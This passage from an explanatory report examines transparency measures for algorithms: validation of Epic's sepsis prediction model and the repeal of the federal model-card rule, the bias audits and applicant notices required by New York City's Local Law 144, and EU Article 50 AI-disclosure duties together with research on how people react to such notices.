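About one alert in eight was correct. Of the 22 patients the model correctly flagged, 17 received antibiotics on time and about 5 did not. Staff would therefore have had to investigate about 38 alerts for each patient whose treatment the model might have sped up.

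The distance between 0.63 and Epic's figures is easier to judge in patients. If the scores of people with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, then

sensitivity = Φ(√2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC) − Φ⁻¹(specificity))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who get no alert, which was 83% at Michigan. An AUC of 0.63 gives a sensitivity of 31%, close to the 33% that the study measured. An AUC of 0.76 gives 52%, and 0.83 gives 65%. So with the same number of false alarms, a model as good as Epic reported would have found roughly 34 to 43 of the 66 patients, and the real one found 22.

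Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study and argued that a higher threshold suits doctors and nurses better. A higher threshold would cut false alarms, but it would miss more than 44 of the 66 patients. The choice of threshold also cannot explain the gap in the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

### Why the factors on the screen could not reveal the gap

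All 181 alerts, including the 159 false ones, would have come with contributing factors. Those factors were real even when the alert was false, since the fast heart rate did raise the score. The model raised no alert for the 44 patients it missed, so nobody had a particular reason to open their scores. As in Amsterdam, the error rate became known only when someone compared thousands of scores with the outcomes.

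Hospitals would have learned more from a few facts about how Epic built and tested the model, most importantly how it defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the 2021 study accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but says it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Hospitals enter these codes to charge for care, so they are a poor guide to when an illness began. An AUC of 0.83 could therefore be correct for predicting billing codes, yet doctors could learn little from it about which patients will soon develop sepsis. Amsterdam's model had a similar weakness, because it learned what staff had labelled "investigation-worthy".

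The list of inputs mattered too. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest that version 1 may have performed poorly partly because it used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives them little new information. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment. A doctor who saw her own antibiotic order among the factors on the display might have guessed the problem, but she couldn't have known how much of the model's overall accuracy depended on such orders.

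The training sites were a weaker warning. The training data came from three health systems, which can't represent every hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of version 1. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A cancer centre that knew where the training data came from would have had reason to hesitate, but no figure on which to base a decision.

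A hospital could have obtained that figure only through local validation, which means testing the model on its own past patients. According to the 2026 paper, hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without doing this. Many relied on what the developer told them, and the 2021 study criticizes developers of proprietary models for circulating performance figures in confidential documents that no outside reviewer has examined.

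### What Epic changed, and how version 2 performs

Epic released version 2 of the model in November 2022. Like Amsterdam's, it is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Hospitals can train it on their own patients. The outcome it predicts changed from a billing code to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ dysfunction.

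Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested version 2 on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, using scores the software produced during actual care. They ran version 1 silently on the same patients, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 did better at every site. The table shows version 2's results with the threshold set separately for each health system so that the model catches 60% of sepsis cases. The last column is calculated from the study's rates.

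| Health system | AUC | Threshold | Share of alerted patients with sepsis | Alerted patients per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | about 190 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | about 150 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | about 80 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | about 50 |

This time Epic's own figures were about right, and if anything low for two of the four systems. But a hospital could not have worked out where to set its alerts from a single AUC. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

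The new version also depends much less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For the cases it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before such an order. An audit by age, sex, race and ethnicity found no major differences in accuracy beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

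Staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that begins within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but does not make any single alert more reliable.

The accuracy figures also leave out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available yet, and they excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that time. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. Counting these patients as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. All four systems had tuned the model to their own patients, so the results may not hold for a hospital that skips this step. The study did not examine whether the alerts save lives.

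According to Epic, more than 100 health care organisations still used version 1 in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2.

### The federal label for predictive tools

The US government responded to the spread of such models with a disclosure rule. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies patient-record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. In the Federal Register (2025), ONC cites a 2021 survey in which 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians reported having certified software.

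In December 2023 ONC finalised the HTI-1 rule, which from January 2025 added requirements for "predictive decision support interventions", such as sepsis alerts and readmission risk scores. Developers that supplied such a tool as part of their certified software had to make 31 "source attributes" available. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule, and Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, describe the attributes. The table groups them by kind and adds what a candid developer could have entered for version 1 of the sepsis model.

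| Kind of attribute | What the developer had to state | A candid entry for version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who built the tool and who paid for it | Epic Systems |
| Purpose | Intended use, patients and users | Early warning of sepsis in hospital patients |
| Risks and limits | Known risks and inappropriate uses | Less accurate in hospitals with many cancer patients or complex cases |
| Development | Training data and inputs | 400,000 encounters at three health systems, 2013 to 2015; inputs include antibiotics |
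| Validation | How and where the tool was tested, and the results | AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for sepsis as defined by billing codes; 0.63 at Michigan by clinical criteria |
| Upkeep | Plans for monitoring and updates | Fixed weights, based on data that ended in 2015 |

The fourth and fifth rows would have given a hospital committee good reason to test the model locally before turning on the alerts. No row could have replaced that test, because the developer can't know how the model will perform on patients it has never scored.

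When ONC finalised the rule, Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to make the attributes available to "a limited set of identified users". In practice, these are people at the hospital or clinic that uses the software. Patients and outside researchers had no right to see the attributes.

Certification tested whether the software could display the attributes. Developers also had to apply risk management to their tools and keep both the attributes and the risk management up to date. But the rule did not require anyone to test a model on other patients to see whether its stated accuracy was right. Hospitals could compare the labels across products because the format was standard, but the information was reported by the developers themselves.

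There is little evidence on how completely developers filled in the attributes. The main evidence on their use is ONC's own statement that clinicians rarely opened them during care. For Epic's AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, the 2026 validation cites a video meeting with two Epic employees on 25 February 2025, nearly two months after the requirement took effect. This suggests that the label had not yet become the obvious place to look for a model's accuracy.

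### The repeal

On 29 December 2025 ONC published a proposal, HTI-5, to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would remove the attributes, which ONC also calls "model cards", along with the risk-management duty. The law firm Reed Smith, in *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, gives two of ONC's reasons: nobody had shown that the cards were clinically useful, and the White House wanted less regulation of AI.

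A large majority of commenters opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the cards' real readers are the teams that govern, buy and check hospital software. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels in a February letter to ONC. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) objected that the government was about to weaken oversight when clinical AI needed more of it, and noted that the card requirement had been the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

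ONC released the final rule on 26 October 2026. The rule removes 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34 and keeps the basic privacy and security requirements. But it still drops the model cards and the risk-management duty, according to Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, so the old duties formally still apply in early December.

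Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's final reasons. Besides citing the lack of use during care, ONC argued that compliance costs discouraged investment and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

The first reason is probably true but proves little. A nurse responding to an alert needs the patient's chart and has no use for a list of the sites that supplied the training data. A committee might read that list once, before the hospital turns the model on, and that could matter more than many views at the bedside. Counts of how often clinicians open the cards don't measure the effect of the committee's reading.

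The estimated saving of $1.55 billion is the present value of about $108 million a year. It covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show that the cards themselves were expensive.

The argument about other regulators doesn't account for the many decision-support tools that, as Nonalgorithmic points out, fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Only the discrimination rule applies to those tools, and it would be hard to call a sepsis model discriminatory under that rule if it performed poorly for everyone, missing two-thirds of cases in every group.

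A better argument for repeal is that the cards played no part in improving Epic's model. Version 2 came out more than two years before the requirement took effect, and it addressed weaknesses that outside researchers had described in public. Those researchers had thousands of patients' scores and outcomes to test the model against, which the rule never gave anyone. Eight months after the cards became compulsory, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. The cards may be useless, or eight months may have been too short a trial, and the repeal makes it unlikely that anyone will find out.

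From 28 December, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require them in purchase contracts and request them again with each update, much as some public agencies require factsheets from vendors. A large university hospital can do this and can also run its own tests of the model, as Michigan did. A small hospital that keeps its entire patient record on one company's software has less bargaining power and fewer data scientists, and was more likely to need a standard label.

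## New York City's hiring law: published bias audits and notices to applicants

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. They must commission an independent bias audit of the tool every year, publish a summary of the results online and notify applicants in advance. By contrast, the federal label for clinical software reached only the hospitals that used a tool, and nobody outside the developer had to check it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes Local Law 144 as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

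The New York City Council passed the law in November 2021 and the mayor returned it unsigned, according to the certified copy of *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021). The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces it, postponed the law's start twice while it wrote the detailed rules. The rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

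### Which tools count, and what employers must do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to produce a simple output, such as a score or ranking, that replaces or "substantially assists" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP considers a tool to meet this standard if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had supported.

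The law can therefore apply to one employer and not to another that uses the same software. If an employer ranks 500 applicants by score and interviews the top 50 without looking further, the law applies. Another employer might give the score 30% of the weight, a recruiter's reading of the application 40% and a work sample 30%, and never let the score overrule the recruiter. The law does not apply to that use, even if a low score keeps many people from getting an interview.

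An employer whose tool is covered by the law must first hire an independent auditor. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, this means the auditor must have had no part in using, developing or distributing the tool, must not work for the employer or the vendor during the audit, and must have no direct or material indirect financial interest in either. The rule text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* bars an employer from using a tool once its latest audit is more than a year old. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules do not specify how auditors get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it.

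The employer must then post a summary of the audit in a conspicuous place on the employment section of its website. The summary includes the results for each group, the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, and the date the employer began using the tool. DCWP keeps no central collection of these summaries.

Finally, *Pramana* (2026), a paper on checking the claims of AI agents, notes that the employer must notify applicants ten business days before using a tool. The notice can appear in the job posting or go to each applicant by email or post. It must disclose the use of the tool and the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for a different selection process. DLA Piper describes this as a right to opt out, but Wright and colleagues point out that the employer may refuse unless another law requires an alternative, for example because of a disability.

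Under Local Law 144, employers face fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day for a missing audit or notice, but no consequence for a bad audit result. Illinois, by contrast, has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect since January 2026, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### Selection rates and impact ratios

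NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) ties the audit to the sex and race categories that employers already report to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Auditors must also cover combinations of the two, such as Asian women. For a tool that decides who moves forward, they calculate two figures:

selection rate = applicants in the group who advance ÷ all applicants in the group

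impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

An invented employer receives 800 applications, and 100 of these applicants do not state their sex.

| | Men | Women | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 300 | 100 |
| Advanced by the tool | 200 | 126 | Not published |
| Selection rate | 50% | 42% | |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.84 | |

US enforcement agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not mention it. The women's ratio of 0.84 is above 0.8, but it would have been 0.79 if seven fewer women had advanced.

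The 100 unknown applicants make even this result uncertain. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how far such gaps could change a ratio by assigning all the unknown applicants to one group. If *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate must lie in this range:

advanced ÷ (applicants + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (advanced + *x*) ÷ (applicants + *x*)

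The women's rate could be anywhere from 31.5% (126/400) to 56.5% (226/400). Dividing by the men's 50% gives impact ratios of 0.63 and 1.13. Neither extreme is likely, but the published ratio of 0.84 is much less certain than it looks.

Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 bias audits published between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and several audits had more applicants with missing data than without. In audits that gave the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. That share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants were spread across groups like the known ones.

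### What a good ratio can hide

The impact ratio compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. It does not measure whether the tool picks the right people, so a tool that picked applicants at random would have ratios close to 1. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 of each could do the job well. The tool advances 40 men, 36 of them capable, and 40 women, 20 of them capable. The impact ratio is 1, yet a capable man has a 90% chance of advancing and a capable woman has a 50% chance. This gap is hard to detect because employers rarely find out how the people they rejected would have done, whereas the researchers at Michigan could compare sepsis scores with what later happened to each patient.

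For tools that produce scores, the rules replace the selection rate with a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median. Employers set their own cut-offs, which are often much higher than the median. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 104 men and 96 women score above the median. The scoring rates are 52% and 48%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only people who score at least 85, and 30 men and 15 women do, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.50. The rules do not require the auditor to calculate this second ratio.

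The required categories do not include age or disability. In 2023 the EEOC settled a case against iTutorGroup, whose software automatically rejected all older applicants. A tool like this could have perfect ratios for sex and race. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

The published figures may not describe the employer that posts them. An auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can rely on an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue probably included results from the same analyses. Auditors may also use "test data" when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did so. In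 some cases, auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results don't measure how the tool treats real people.

An audit also does not have to explain why the employer adopted the tool, and 62% of the audits in the sample did not identify the job it was used for. By contrast, Amsterdam's record of its welfare model stated the model's purpose, and the Participation Council objected to that purpose. An applicant in New York cannot judge from an impact ratio whether, for instance, a video interview is a sensible way to choose an accountant.

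### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested which bias audits and notices a job seeker could find. They began with 568 employers that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, added leading internship providers and companies already known to have published audits, and removed those far from New York City. They then drew a random sample of 391 from the remaining 511. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched these employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The sample leans towards professional jobs, so it may not represent others, such as retail or warehouse work.

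| | Employers | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. The totals include two audits that the students missed but employers supplied when the researchers wrote to them.

The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons for finding nothing. The right-hand column shows how the city's rules apply to each.

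| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no automated tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool meets one of the three tests |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it has misapplied the tests |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It has an audit but withholds it to limit legal risk | Yes, if it uses the tool |
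| It sends the notice by email or post | Not by leaving the notice off its website |
| It has posted the documents where few people look | Possibly, since the summary must be conspicuous |

The researchers call this situation "null compliance", a term that describes what outsiders can know, not what the employer has done. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers. The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

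### When the employer decides whether the law applies

The third reason in the table causes the most trouble. Whether the law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives its output, which only the employer knows. The employer does not have to tell anyone whether it concluded that the tool is covered, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that conclusion. Of the 26 employers that completed the researchers' survey, 23 answered that the law did not apply to them, and all 23 may have been right. One employer in the study had posted a bias audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered. Other companies announced that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that is not enough to exempt a tool from the law.

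Employers also have a financial reason to decide that they are exempt. The largest fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year ($1,500 × 365), and a federal discrimination case can cost much more. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.7 gives a rejected applicant's lawyer useful evidence, and no federal rule protects employers that publish such results to comply with a city law. In a companion study by Groves and colleagues, some auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

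Wright and colleagues found only nine impact ratios below 0.8 among the 386 published, or about 2%, although auditors in the companion study thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that threshold. One employer had taken down an audit with low ratios before the search began. It is plausible that employers withheld unfavorable audits, but the researchers could not prove it, and some employers may have chosen better tools.

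The larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues looks less favourable, since 53% of its audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. An audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations of the two. If 2.3% of ratios were low and were spread randomly across audits, about 42% of audits with all 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

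Regulations often let organisations judge whether a rule covers them. Under New York City's law, this may benefit applicants, because an employer can avoid the audit by giving the software less influence. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. But applicants cannot tell whether an employer has reduced a tool's influence or merely described its process differently.

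Wright and colleagues would define the tools by their purpose, so that the law covers any system that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the city before they use a tool. A more modest change would follow the EU's AI Act, which requires a developer to register an Annex III system even if it considers the system low-risk. New York could likewise require employers to file a short statement of which tool they use and why they consider it exempt. The city could then check that statement, whereas now it can only guess why an employer has disclosed nothing.

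### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and judged the enforcement system ineffective. The fullest summary is *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, written by Timko and Schmidt for DCI Consulting Group. DCI sells bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper and the Washington Legal Foundation give similar accounts.

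The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) relied mainly on complaints and received very few. In testimony to the City Council, the department had mentioned this low number and promised an "education-first approach", but the state's auditors found little such education. The auditors also made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

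Even a perfect complaint hotline would miss many violations, because applicants who get no notice usually have no reason to suspect that software scored them. An employer that ignores the law completely is therefore less likely to draw a complaint than one that publishes a poor audit.

DCWP had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one problem. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the bias auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. No court or agency has confirmed these violations, and several may concern the same company. DCWP had not used its own formal enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help, though it admitted that its technical expertise was limited.

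All 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the check covered only employers that had visibly tried to comply. It could not show how many others had failed to publish a required audit.

The sources disagree on whether the law lets DCWP investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues write that it does not, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that it does, but that DCWP rarely did so. The Comptroller's reading seems more likely, because DCWP attributed its reliance on complaints to a lack of resources, not a lack of authority.

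### The agency's reply, and 2026

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That is a weak defence, because it would have found little evidence even if violations were common. It had checked only companies that had published audits, and it relied on a complaint line that lost most of the test calls.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, closer reviews of bias audits, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. These measures should improve how it handles the cases that reach it. But it declined the measures most likely to reveal employers that had wrongly exempted themselves: studying why complaints were so rare, setting up a process for finding violations without them, and fully investigating the potential violations that the state's auditors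 had identified.

Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division under him. The law firm advises companies to include their automated hiring tools when they list possible enforcement targets, though much of the agency's early attention has gone to prices and subscriptions. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how these tools affect employees.

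These changes make stricter enforcement more likely, but they do not change the three tests. A larger staff could demand an employer's internal records and check its claim to be exempt, but applicants still could not do either.

### What applicants could do with the information

In principle, an applicant who gets ten business days' notice has enough time to avoid the employer, ask for another process or request an accommodation for a disability. If enough people avoided employers with poor audit results, companies would have a reason to buy fairer tools.

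Most of the students could not find the documents, even with training. They clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit. Some employers had put the documents in website footers or among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be bias audits were bias audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the study's partners, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the information.

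Finding an audit would not have helped applicants much either. Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 distinct reports they found explained its results well enough to guide a decision. An applicant who understood an impact ratio of 0.84 would still not know how the employer's human recruiters treat people like her, because no law requires companies to publish the same figure for recruiters. Amsterdam found bias in its caseworkers only because it tested them as well as its model. Few people who need a job will turn one down over a ratio that may come from other companies' data. The law gave ordinary applicants very little they could act on, except for the few who received a clear notice and needed an accommodation.

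The published audits were more useful to researchers, who could compare them, expose their weaknesses and give the city and state a list of companies to check. Employers may have benefited too. Wright and colleagues think the law's main effect may be to make employers consider what their tools do and whether they need them.

### A notice is not a reason for rejection

Suppose an applicant returns to work after two years of caring for her father, and a tool ranks her too low for an interview. She knew beforehand from the notice that software would assess her experience and communication skills, and she learned from the audit that women advanced at 84% of the men's rate. But she cannot learn from either document why she was rejected.

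With an explanation like the refused borrower's, she might learn that the two-year gap had lowered her score most, and she could then argue that the gap was irrelevant to the job. *Pramana* notes that applicant-tracking software screens out caregivers with such gaps. Local Law 144 gives her no right to this explanation. Recruitment is one of the uses listed in Annex III of the EU's AI Act, so Article 86 could give an applicant in Europe such a right once the postponed rules apply.

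One advantage of the notice over an explanation is that it arrives before the decision, while an applicant can still ask for a different process. A law could require both, but Connecticut's legislators recently chose not to. Their law on automated employment decisions, which draws on New York's and takes effect in October 2027, requires a fuller notice that names the tool, the personal data it analyses and the sources of that data, but it does not require a bias audit. An earlier version would also have made employers state the main reasons for an adverse decision, but the legislators removed that duty before passing the bill.

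## Telling consumers that they are dealing with AI

A job applicant in New York should learn in advance which qualifications a hiring tool assesses, but consumers more often get a simple, one-sentence notice that they are chatting with AI, or that AI made a phone call or wrote a text. EU law has required such notices in many situations since August 2026, and researchers have run dozens of experiments on how people react to them.

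### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides transparency obligations between developers and deployers. The table is based on the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

| Who must act | What they must do | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of chatbots, voice agents and similar systems | Design the system so that people learn they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
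| Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video | Add machine-readable marks so that software can detect the output | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Inform the people exposed to it | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers who publish deepfakes | Disclose that AI made or altered the content | 2 August 2026 |
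| Deployers who publish AI-written text on matters of public interest | Disclose this, unless the text had human review or editorial control | 2 August 2026 |

The European Union barely changed Article 50 when it postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The only change gave developers whose generative systems were already on the market four more months to add the marks, and that period ended on 2 December. Reed Smith notes that deepfakes and other output from before 2 August need no label.

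The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a business counts as a developer if it has a system built and puts it into service under its own name, so a shop can count as the developer of its own chatbot. The notice that people are dealing with AI must be clear and must reach them "at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure", according to the Act's text as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Developers can choose the wording and design. According to the Commission's summary, they don't need a notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with AI.

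California passed a narrower law in 2018, in force since July 2019. As passed, it prohibits using a bot online to mislead a person in California about the bot's artificial identity, with the aim of deceiving them about a message's content to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law applies to the bot's user, not its developer. Because it requires intent, a shop that added a chatbot to its website without notice, but with no plan to deceive, would probably comply. The shop could still break the EU rule unless the chatbot was obviously a machine. The California law covers only online accounts, so it does not apply to a sales call in a synthetic voice.

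The Commission expects the EU notices to help people make informed decisions and judge how much to rely on AI. Experiments can test both expectations.

### Sales calls in 2019

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment, which randomly assigned more than 6,200 people to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human employee. The people were customers of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS.

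Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers learned before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%. For example, if an undisclosed chatbot sold to 20 of every 100 customers, an inexperienced employee would sell to 5 and a disclosed chatbot to about 4. Customers who knew were curt with the chatbot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

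Disclosure hurt sales less when it came late, and Luo and colleagues present delay as a way to soften the effect. Delay helps the seller because customers learn that they are dealing with AI when the information is less useful to them. Article 50 now rules out this tactic in the EU, since a notice at the end of a call comes after the first interaction.

The study covers one company and predates ChatGPT, when few people had held a real conversation with a machine. The effect was weaker among customers with experience of AI, so the drop might well be smaller today. Purchase rates also can't show whether the notice harmed anyone, because a customer who hung up may have missed a good offer or avoided a bad one.

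### Trust in people who admit using AI

Some notices concern a person who used AI, not a machine that talks to customers. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona studied this situation in *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025). They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, according to the business news site Verdict. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed their use of AI. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three examples:

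- students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading;
- investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use;
- clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less.

*LLM or Human?* (2026) notes in a review of this research that people who liked AI or thought it was accurate reacted less strongly to disclosure. Even frequent users of AI, however, had less trust in those who disclosed using it. Being exposed by somebody else reduced trust more than admitting it.

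Schilke and Reimann then looked for the cause in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), using written interviews and an experiment in which participants judged a described situation. Their results suggest that disclosure makes a person's way of working seem unusual, which makes the person seem less committed to the job, then less authentic, and therefore less trustworthy. This can happen even if the work is no worse. But a client who has worked with a designer for years has other grounds for trust, which a short experiment can't reproduce.

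### Is the penalty fading?

In a University of Arizona article about their findings, Schilke and Reimann leave open whether people will stop minding as AI becomes more common. Two large meta-analyses, which pool results from many earlier studies, are relevant to this question.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from two decades of experiments with 76,142 participants. The average reaction to AI was negative, with a Cohen's *d* of −0.21 (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores). If scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the people who dealt with AI gave scores below the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. The aversion was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years. The 440 results ranged from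 strongly negative to strongly positive.

*A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion. Across 468 results from 82,751 participants, customers still responded less favourably to AI agents on average. Both analyses cover reactions to AI in general, so neither isolates the effect of notifying consumers that they are dealing with AI.

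Studies of notices give mixed results. In advertising, MediaCat's *AI disclosure* describes eight studies in which disclosing AI reduced click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. The effect was weaker for brands that emphasised the efficiency of machines and stronger for handmade products, which makes sense because people who buy them are partly paying for human work. But *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports a benefit from disclosing ChatGPT's role, in both a field experiment on social media and a survey experiment. That work dates from ChatGPT's early years, and novelty may have contributed to the benefit.

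*AI disclosure dilemma*, from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, reports two experiments with more than 4,000 people. An "AI-generated" label lowered trust in a news story by 7 to 14 percentage points, whether the story was true or false. The label therefore did not help readers tell the two apart, which counts against the Commission's hope that people will adjust their trust sensibly.

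More explanation doesn't seem to solve the problem. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports A/B tests in which learning that journalists had used AI affected readers more than any reassurance about why or how they had used it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) found that only detailed disclosures lowered trust, while one-line notices led readers to check sources more often. The effect of the one-line notices would be close to what the Commission wants, but the study had only 40 participants.

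### A label compared with a statement of purpose

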